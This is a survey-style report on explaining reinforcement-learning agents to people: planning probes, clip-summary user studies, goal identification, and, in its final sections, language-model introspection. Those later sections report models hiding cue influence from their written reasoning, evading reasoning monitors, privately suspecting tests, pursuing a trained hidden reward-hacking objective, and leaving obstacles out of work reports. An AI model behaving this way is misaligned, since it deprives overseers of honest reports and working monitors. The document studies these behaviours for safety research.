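### Changing a plan inside a network

In at least one network, the expected outcome helped cause the agent's actions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent has no separate model for predicting the results of its moves. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its internal activity to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step there and where it would push any box. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.

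Being able to read a plan doesn't show that the agent uses it, so they altered the plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route. Then they changed the network's activity to mark the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and to mark the start of the long route as its next direction. For comparison, they made changes of a similar size using random patterns. The ranges cover the network's three layers:

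| | Learned patterns | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56–81% | 4–32% |

An explanation such as "it is going up in order to push this box round the wall" could be faithful for this agent, because changing the planned route usually changed what the agent did. To find the plan, Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts the network might use and read its internal activity. The IxDRL toolkit records only a network's outputs, so it would have missed the plan.

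## Do the explanations help people understand the agent?

Short videos of well-chosen moments help people pick the better of two agents, and some written explanations help them predict what a team of agents will do. People find it much harder to identify an agent's goal or its main fault. How well people think they understand an explanation also poorly predicts how well they do on these tasks.

### Choosing moments by what is at stake

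Most of these studies show people clips of the agent. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) notes that people find an agent's numerical rewards and costs overwhelming when the task is complex. Watching whole runs is easier but slow, and much of what an agent does is routine, so someone has to choose which parts to show.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) chooses moments for a summary by how much depends on the agent's next action. It defines a state's importance as the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values, which also serves as a measure of riskiness. In the corridor, importance is 0.81 in room 1, 1.71 in room 2 and 1.90 in room 3, so a summary would show room 3 first. This order stays the same when a designer adds rewards for progress, unlike the corridor's local maxima.

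The algorithm records the agent over 50 games and keeps clips of the five most important moments. Each clip lasts 40 time steps, ten of them after the important moment. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one saved, a clip of the new state replaces the clip of that one.

The five clips may all show similar situations. To prevent this, a variant compares each new state only with the most similar one on the list. Suppose the list holds an escape from a ghost with an importance of 90 and a power pellet with an importance of 40. Under the original rule, a second escape with an importance of 80 would replace the pellet. The variant compares the second escape with the first and discards it because its importance is lower, so the pellet stays on the list.

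Amir and Amir tested both versions on three agents that played Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with highlights as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were most misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of telling the two weaker agents apart were about four times as high with the variant as with the original version.

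In the second experiment, people chose better with highlights than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

The method also depends on the agent's own Q-values, and a badly trained agent may give low importance to a moment that a person would consider vital. Even with good Q-values, two agents that act alike in the most important states may differ greatly in ability elsewhere, and their summaries will look similar. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out this problem and proposes showing people where the agents disagree.

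### Critical states and when to take over

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar idea to help people decide when to take control from a robot. In the paper, a state is critical if the best action's Q-value exceeds the average Q-value of all actions by more than a chosen threshold.

Using the average instead of the lowest value can change which states rank as most important. Suppose that in one state a frog has three safe moves worth 100 each and one fatal move worth 0. In a second state, it has one safe move worth 100 and three fatal moves worth 0 each. Amir and Amir's formula gives both states an importance of 100, but the gap between best and average is 25 in the first state and 75 in the second, where a random move would usually be fatal.

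Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 time steps of a simulated car on a motorway and kept the 10% with the largest gaps. They sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed people the most critical state from each group.

Sixty people judged two driving policies. One crashed once every 700 time steps. The other crashed once every 640 and failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. A third of the participants saw critical states, a third saw a minute of ordinary driving, and a third saw random states. They all then said how likely they would be to take control in nine situations.

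Only the people who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one. They also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but that difference wasn't significant. They took control from both policies less often than the other participants did. This is harder to judge because the study didn't simulate what would have happened after each decision, so nobody knows how many crashes the interventions would have prevented or how many people trusted the car too much.

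An earlier experiment with 72 people and the game Pong suggests that viewers notice some faults more easily than others. Huang and colleagues constructed sets of critical states, each set with at most one error. Trust fell sharply when the agent moved the wrong way in a critical state. It did not fall significantly when a critical state was missing from the set, an error that viewers can spot only by thinking of what they haven't seen. Almost half of those who saw a faultless set still took control in a critical situation that the agent could handle.

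### How a Frogger summary is put together

Sequeira and Gervasio build their summaries the same way as Amir and Amir, but choose moments by interestingness elements, such as local maxima or rarely visited states. Each clip lasts 21 time steps, or about five seconds, with the chosen moment in the middle. Clips fade in and out to help viewers see which moment matters.

If there are more candidates than places, the system keeps the set of clips with the highest product:

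diversity = largest distance between any two clips × smallest distance between any two clips

For Frogger, the distance was the difference in game score between the two moments. Suppose the system has room for three clips and must choose from four candidates, taken when the score was 0, 10, 50 and 100. Keeping 0, 50 and 100 gives 100 × 50 = 5,000. Keeping 0, 10 and 100 gives 100 × 10 = 1,000, because two of the clips come from almost the same stage of the game.

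Sequeira and Gervasio made 11 kinds of summary. Six contained four clips of a single type: maxima, minima, certain choices, uncertain choices, frequent situations or infrequent situations. Three contained two clips each of two opposite types, such as frequent and infrequent situations. Another had six clips, one of each type. The last was a single sequence of up to 80 time steps, from a minimum to a maximum.

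### What viewers learned from the clips

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded five who got at most two of five quiz questions right or finished in under six minutes, which left 77. Each person saw six of the 11 kinds of summary, picked at random, so between 36 and 50 people judged each kind. The optimized, high-vision and fear-water agents always appeared side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" so that viewers would think they were watching people.

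Viewers chose the parts of the screen where each agent normally spent its time and where it needed more practice. They also rated, from 1 to 5, whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. Sequeira and Gervasio compared these answers with the agents' record in the 2,000 test games.

The table shows how far the answers diverged from that record, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). The first column of figures averages the published results over three agents and both questions about parts of the screen. The other two columns show how well viewers judged the agents relative to each other.

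| Summary | Time and practice in each part of the screen | Ability to reach high levels | Need for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Frequent | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Sequence from minimum to maximum | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One clip of each type | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Uncertain | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
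| Certain | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Minima | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Infrequent | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The mixture of frequent and infrequent situations did well on all three measures, but no summary worked for every agent. Even with this mixture, the divergence for where the agent spent its time was 0.50 for the fear-water agent, compared with 0.03 for the optimized agent.

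Showing only good moments hid how the high-vision agent usually played. Viewers who saw only its maxima or its certain choices had a divergence of 0.70 on where it spent its time. Its maxima were probably moments near a lilypad, so they would not show its long spells on the road. Viewers who saw only minima instead underrated the optimized agent and thought all three agents had similar limitations.

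However, good moments alone were often enough for people to rank the agents. Clips of choices the agent was certain about gave divergences of just 0.09 and 0.02 on the two relative measures. This is consistent with the Ms. Pacman results, where highlights helped people who only had to pick the better player.

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that the summary with one clip of each type worked poorly, perhaps because its variety confused people and half its clips showed minima, rare situations or uncertain choices. The results support this for judging the agents' relative ability, but this summary did better than most on the questions about parts of the screen. Its viewers were the least confident and viewers of the single sequence were the most confident, but the differences were small, and the effect of summary type was not significant by the p < 0.01 threshold used in the study's other tests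 (p = 0.047).

Everyone shown a given summary apparently saw the same clips, so some of the differences in the table may come from which clips happened to be chosen. Repeating the study with new clips would show how much the choice matters.

### Why viewers misread the fear-water agent

The fear-water agent's main fault is that it won't jump onto the logs, but viewers got the impression that it needed practice equally everywhere. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this to its monotonous behaviour, which left little difference between the kinds of summary. The type of summary had a much smaller effect on viewers' ratings of this agent (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on their ratings of the other two (0.32 to 0.40).

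Taking the clips only from test games made things worse. The agent no longer went onto the river in those games, so the clips could not show its earlier uncertainty on the logs. Viewers saw a frog wandering on the grass and getting hit by cars, and had to infer the problem from its failure to jump onto the logs.

The scoring also counted against viewers who did work this out. Sequeira and Gervasio judged where an agent needed practice by how many times it died in each part of the screen. The fear-water agent never died in the river, so the river got the lowest weight, and a viewer who correctly answered "the river" would have been scored as badly wrong.

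A separate comparison of viewers' ratings of each agent with that agent's results had a similar flaw. It used the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 to 1. The fear-water agent reached level 1 and lost three lives in every test game, so its results did not vary. Results like these are almost the maximum distance from any varied set of answers, even one with the right average. The published distances for this agent are 0.98 or 0.99 for every summary and both ratings, and they would have been about as high even if viewers had understood the agent perfectly.

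The fault was already visible in the explanation layer's figures, since all three of the agent's learned goals contradicted the designer's list, but viewers never saw those figures. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest, but did not test, adding overall performance figures to the clips, with short descriptions of what each clip shows. For example, viewers could read in a caption that the frog on the river bank is in the situation it values most.

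### Naming the agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested directly whether people can tell what an agent is trying to do. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards. One earned reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every time step it survived, so its goal was to lose a life quickly.

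One hundred people each saw a game situation with an explanation of one agent's decision, and picked its goal from the four. They did this four times for each of four kinds of explanation:

- **Similar training moments.** A video of what the agent did from a similar situation in training.
- **Predicted rewards.** A chart and text describing the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps.
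- **Action description.** A sentence naming the agent's next action.
- **Saliency map.** An image highlighting what most influenced the next action.

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The middle columns of this table combine the answers that people marked "confident" or "very confident":

| Explanation | Correct answers | Share given confidently | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
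|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training moments | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Action description | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the videos worked for all four goals. They worked best for the agent that hunted ghosts (69.3%) and worst for the one that ate dots (40.5%), which people often mistook for the ghost hunter.

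Much of the success of the predicted rewards came from the agent that was trying to lose a life. People could recognize it by the minus sign, since it was the only agent with negative rewards, and they identified it 50.5% of the time. They identified the other three goals about 30% of the time on average.

The action descriptions seemed to work for the agent that was trying to survive, with 46.5% of answers correct. But people chose "survive" for 36% of action descriptions across all agents, so much of this accuracy may come from "survive" being a popular guess. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network rely on different parts of the image for the same goal.

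A single action or image reveals little about which goal the agent has, because a step to the left can serve any of the four. A video shows what the agent eats and avoids. The study had no group that watched the agent play on from the situation in question, so it doesn't show whether a similar moment from training is any better than ordinary footage.

### Confidence without accuracy

With the videos, confident answers were more accurate than unconfident ones. With the action descriptions, people who were "very confident" were right only 20.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. More than half of the answers in this group were confident, although they were hardly better than chance.

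People's ratings of their own understanding did not match their accuracy either. They rated the action descriptions almost as highly as the videos, although the share of correct answers was 24 percentage points higher with the videos. They gave the lowest ratings to the predicted rewards, which came second in accuracy. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, and people may not notice how little they learn from it about the agent's goal.

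This weakens the evidence from studies that rely on ratings, such as the survey that compared percentages with Q-values as explanations of a robot's actions.

Towers and colleagues mention several weaknesses of their study. Some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions, and the agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly. The participants were also members of the public, and engineers who debug agents might find predicted rewards more useful.

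### Predicting what a team will do

An operator working with several robots needs to know which robot will do what, and in which order. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) summarize the behavior of teams in which each agent follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings.

The method goes through each agent's list of completed tasks and draws an arrow from each task to the next. A task that two agents do together appears once, with both their names. For example, suppose robot 1 clears rubble and robot 2 puts out a fire before they lift a victim together. Arrows lead from clearing the rubble and putting out the fire to the lift, but no arrow connects the first two tasks, because the records don't show which came first.

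The method uses these gaps when it answers "when", "why not" and "what" questions. It reports that a task "must" come first if the order is clear, and that the task "may" need to come first if the order is unclear.

In a study with 20 people, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with these summaries, compared with 3.1 with separate flowcharts of each agent's behaviour. In another study, 21 people used the written answers to predict what the agents would do. They were right significantly more often than with a simpler method on all three types of question, and they took no longer.

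The simpler method was a weak baseline. It came from work on single agents, left out how the agents' tasks fitted together, and didn't include the word "may" to express uncertainty. The result shows that people can use information about cooperation and uncertainty, but not that this way of presenting it is better than another with the same content.

For the summaries, the ratings again did not match the scores. Before rating each method, participants learned how many questions they had answered correctly, but they rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness. Boggess and colleagues think people may have liked the familiar look of the flowcharts. The written answers did better on all seven scales.

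Two other studies from 2026 also ask for predictions. In *CausalXRL*, participants watch a clip of a small strategy game, write down which events they think cause which, and then predict what will happen a few steps later. Only one of the two groups gets explanations, so comparing them can show whether explanations help beyond watching the clip.

In *ReShap*, participants see a simplified version of the agent's policy, such as a decision tree, and use it to work out the next action. This tests whether people can follow the simplified policy, but the agent may act differently. If the tree matches the agent 80% of the time and people read it correctly 90% of the time, they will predict the agent's action correctly in about 72% of cases, not counting misreadings that happen to give the right answer.

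### Repairing a fault

The system in *Interactive Explanations* builds on the three levels of introspection and lets people act on what they learn. Its agent plays a copy of Super Mario Bros. A user pauses the game and asks a "why" or "why not" question. The answer includes two features of the situation, along with how safe the action seems and what the agent's goal is. To find the goal, the system runs the game two seconds ahead and checks which part of the reward grows most.

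The user can then correct the explanation by choosing other features, a better action or a different goal. The system trains the agent, starting with the suggested action, in a small practice area where only the chosen goal earns a reward. Once the agent has reached the goal three times, the system applies the new behaviour to every situation that fits the user's description. This takes 5 to 30 seconds.

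Thirteen people who were not experts in reinforcement learning tried to fix an agent that failed at three points in a level. Twelve of them got it to the end, and they took 25 minutes on average to deal with the three faults. Eight made all the changes they wanted.

One fault made the agent run into enemies when there were coins overhead. According to the explanation, running right was certainly safe. This was false, but it helped with diagnosis because it showed that the agent's estimates of what would happen next were wrong. Changing the reward would not have been the obvious remedy for that. The researchers trained eight new agents with altered rewards, which took three to seven hours. Six overcame the other two faults, but none overcame this one.

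The study had no group that could correct the agent without seeing explanations. Twelve successes out of 13 show that the whole system works, but the quick retraining may account for most of that success. Users most often named the action and goal as the most useful parts of the explanation, and these are also the parts they edited to make a repair.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a design that can separate the two. Each participant responds to three kinds of request by showing a real robot arm how to correct its behaviour. One kind includes an explanation of which feature the robot has not learned to handle properly, such as a person or a laptop on the table. In another, participants watch the robot act and must diagnose the problem themselves. Because everyone tries all three, the study can compare how much the robot learns from each person's demonstrations with and without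 the explanation.

### What each kind of test measures

User studies of any sort are uncommon in this field. Towers and colleagues cite a survey that found them in only 16 of 74 papers. Those that exist set people quite different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another:

| What participants do | What success shows | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Rank agents | They can pick the better one | Whether even the better one is good enough, and what is wrong with the other |
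| Decide when to take control | They can recognise situations the agent may handle badly | Whether taking control would improve the result |
| Predict actions or events | They can anticipate behaviour in situations like those shown | Whether they know the goal, and can predict behaviour in new settings |
| Name the goal | They can tell the listed goals apart | Whether they would think of a goal that isn't on the list |
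| Repair a fault | They can improve the agent with the tools provided | Whether the explanation helped, unless another group works without it |

The difference between predicting actions and naming goals matters most for an agent like the one in CoinRun, whose moves in training fitted two goals: getting the coin and running to the end of the level. A list of goals would help only if it included running to the end of the level.

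The Frogger agents would suit a stricter test of introspective reports because their faults are known. One group could watch random clips of the fear-water agent, another could watch selected clips, and a third could also see the situations it values most and the list of contradictory goals. Each person would describe the fault in their own words and then change the agent's vision, its reward or its starting values. Retraining the agent with each person's change would show whether the report had led them to the right repair.

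## Can agents that speak report on themselves more directly?

Agents that speak can report on themselves more directly, but only to a limited extent. In simple tests, language models predicted their own answers better than other models trained on the same evidence did, but this advantage disappeared on harder questions. Language models can also partly describe preferences that researchers trained into them, though their written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced their answers.

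### A report that the agent writes itself

A language model fits this report's definition of an agent. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next word or piece of a word, and its policy gives each possible action a probability. It first learns to imitate a vast amount of human writing. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which a person, another model or an automatic check scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

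People can ask an agent that speaks what it wants, but its reply is another action from the same policy. The reply depends on what people have written about AI, how the question is worded and which replies training rewarded. A model might say that it prefers cautious plans because it does choose them, or because training rewarded it for saying so. An explanation layer avoids this problem because its designer fixes the formula for a local maximum in advance, and the agent gets no reward for appearing to have one goal instead of another.

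### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

A model has privileged access if it can learn facts about itself that an outside observer can't learn from the same evidence. An explanation layer doesn't have privileged access, because an outside observer can read the same tables.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could predict its own answers. They asked the model about the answer it would give to a hypothetical prompt, for example whether it would continue a number sequence with an even or an odd number. The model had to predict this without first writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the prompt separately and compared its answer with the prediction.

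Before any special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples were the only source of knowledge, the second model should do equally well, or better if it is more capable. The first two rows show results on kinds of task that were not in the training examples:

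| What the models had to predict | Model predicting itself | Other model predicting it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether Llama 70B changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama's behaviour much less accurately than Llama did. More examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

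Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorized a description of itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour better.

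Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, internally working out what it would answer and then reporting the property it was asked about. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". Training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while training it on another model's behaviour cut the error only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so Llama could not have copied the probabilities from them.

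Simulation would also explain the failures. The models could not predict the length of a long response or the name of the main character in a story they would write, perhaps because they can't compose a whole story internally before answering. Where simulation works, a user could get the same information more reliably by running the model on the prompt.

The last row of the table matters more for explanations because it concerns what influences an answer. On that question, the model had no advantage over an outsider.

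Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation gives privileged access, but argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent something about its own internal states, such as that it guessed an answer. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a decision and the model's report about it share the same computation inside the network. A report could pass that check without correctly stating the model's reasons, so testers would still need to examine its content.

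### Preferences that researchers put there

Researchers can judge a model's account of its goals more easily if they know what they trained it to pursue, as with the Frogger agents. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in particular ways, such as making risk-seeking decisions. The models could describe these tendencies when asked, as Lederman and Mahowald (2026) recount in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*.

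This doesn't demonstrate privileged access, because another model that read the training examples could also conclude that they favour risk. The result is still useful to someone who has the model but not its training data, since asking the model may reveal a tendency the developer never disclosed.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using random weights for different features, so that the models could not guess their preferences from general knowledge. They then asked the models how heavily each feature counted. When choosing between flats, for example, one model might give a lot of weight to ceiling height and hardly any to price. According to Singh and colleagues, the models reported their weights accurately, and the study had strong controls to rule out the possibility that the models inferred the weights from the input.

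The models therefore had some information about their new preferences, but an outsider with enough logged choices could also estimate the weights by ordinary regression. Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training rather than observed their own decisions as they made them.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to train this kind of reporting. Researchers first make many versions of a model, each with a known behaviour. One version, for example, answers maths questions correctly only if the user gives a password. They then train one small set of extra weights that makes each version describe its own behaviour. To test these weights, they add them to versions not used in training and have another language model score the descriptions from 1 to 10.

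The add-on is somewhere between speech and an explanation layer, because the model produces the words but a component trained separately from its behaviour determines how it reports. The test on unseen versions is essential because the add-on might only have learned a list of likely behaviours and be picking one.

### When an outsider does just as well

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 found that outsiders could also learn what models appeared to know about themselves. Song and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than those of other models.

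*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies the same standard to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. A model writes a sentence and reports whether its temperature was high or low. Other models estimate the temperature from only the prompt and the sentence. A strange sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader, so a correct report is weak evidence of introspection unless the model that wrote the sentence is more accurate than the others. Singh and colleagues cite this work as evidence that apparent successes can fail the stricter test.

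Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models had to predict labels that came from their own internal activity. One set of labels measured whether a model relied more on what it had learned or on a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome." They trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from only the network's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without access to the false statement or anything the network did with it.

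For one set of labels, the classifiers were right 50% of the time and Llama 46%. In the same comparison with Gemma, another model, the classifiers were right 57% of the time and Gemma 48%. The labels came from internal activity, but a model could predict them from the input alone.

### Detecting an injected concept

A stronger design puts the evidence inside the network, so that it can't be found by reading the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added patterns associated with particular concepts to the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models. The models sometimes noticed this and named the concept, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. When the concept was text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported it immediately, before its own output could have given it a clue.

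Lindsey warns that some details in the model's answers, such as its description of the capitals as "overly intense", may be embellishments. The instructions may encourage embellishment, since in the version printed in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researcher tells the model that half the trials will contain an injected "thought" and asks what the thought is about.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the model detects that someone altered its internal activity or only that something is unusual. To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its internal activity.

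Llama and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when asked to choose between an injection and nothing, but they also often classified the "obsessed" prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added a third option, manipulation of the text, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Lederman and Mahowald reach a related conclusion from experiments in which models detected that something was wrong but couldn't identify the injected concept.

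The results conflict on whether models can name what was injected, but the studies used different models, and Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude version that Lindsey used. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two kinds of interference apart. An agent that can only detect something unusual could still alert an operator, as a peak in incongruity does, but it could not reliably explain the cause.

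### Stated confidence and written reasoning

Testers can check the calibration of a model's stated confidence as they would any other reported probability. A model can predict its own answers well and still be poorly calibrated about whether they are correct. For example, it may correctly predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia nine times out of ten, even though that answer is wrong. Binder and colleagues mention a 2022 test of whether models predict their own knowledge better than other models do. Results were mixed but generally positive for models at about the level of GPT-3.

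Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text often omits real influences on the answer, though it looks like a direct record of the model's reasons. When researchers planted hints in prompts, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

Training can make models more likely to report what influenced their answers. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first taught a model to admit when a cue had influenced it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing wrong answers that new cues pointed to. By the end, the model exploited a cue without saying so in 6% of its responses, compared with 88% without the first stage of training. It still exploited the cues, but it mentioned their influence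 94% of the time, so a monitor could detect this.

Training could also make written reasoning less informative. A model that loses reward when its reasoning mentions a shortcut might learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Google says in its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, so that the monitors keep working.

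Models are also getting better at keeping things out of their reasoning. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking shaped its reasoning as instructed only 0.3% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. By late 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

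A model may also leave its reasoning unwritten simply because it doesn't need to write it down. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach is to read the network's internal activity without asking the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Both are rewarded for accurate reconstruction.

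This is an explanation layer that writes prose. Like the SRI tables, it doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to reveal. But unlike a count of visits, a generated description can contain invented details. Training rewards descriptions for helping the second copy reconstruct the numbers, not directly for being true or easy to read.

In some tests, the method's descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, although it did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported this finding with other methods. The technology site Noqta reports that such descriptions appeared in about 16% of tests involving destructive code and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. This difference makes it less likely that the translator produces such suspicions regardless of context.

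The tools have also been tested on a model whose hidden objective was known. Anthropic trained the model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and it learned 52 behaviours that served this objective. According to Noqta, automated investigators with the translation tool identified the hidden objective 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for those without it.

The advantage disappeared in a test of what causes ordinary behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues edited prompts to see which changes altered a model's response, and asked automated investigators to predict the results (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026). Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than those who had only read the conversation. A tool can therefore show that a model suspects it is being tested without helping anyone predict whether that suspicion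 changes its behaviour.

In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining how networks work to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

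### Checking answers against records

Records are most useful for checking claims about what an agent did. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A log of commands and results would show a failed step even if the model didn't mention it. It could also show how often the model had tried an alternative, which the model may not be able to recall.

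But someone has to decide what to look for in a log, just as the designer had to list the goals in Frogger. A model's description of itself as risk-seeking can suggest a tendency that nobody had thought to look for. Testers can then check this by offering the model safe and risky options with the same average payoff and counting how often it picks the risky one.

Neither method would necessarily have revealed the CoinRun agent's goal during training. If the agent could have spoken, it might have named the coin or the end of the level, and testers would still have had to move the coin to check its answer.
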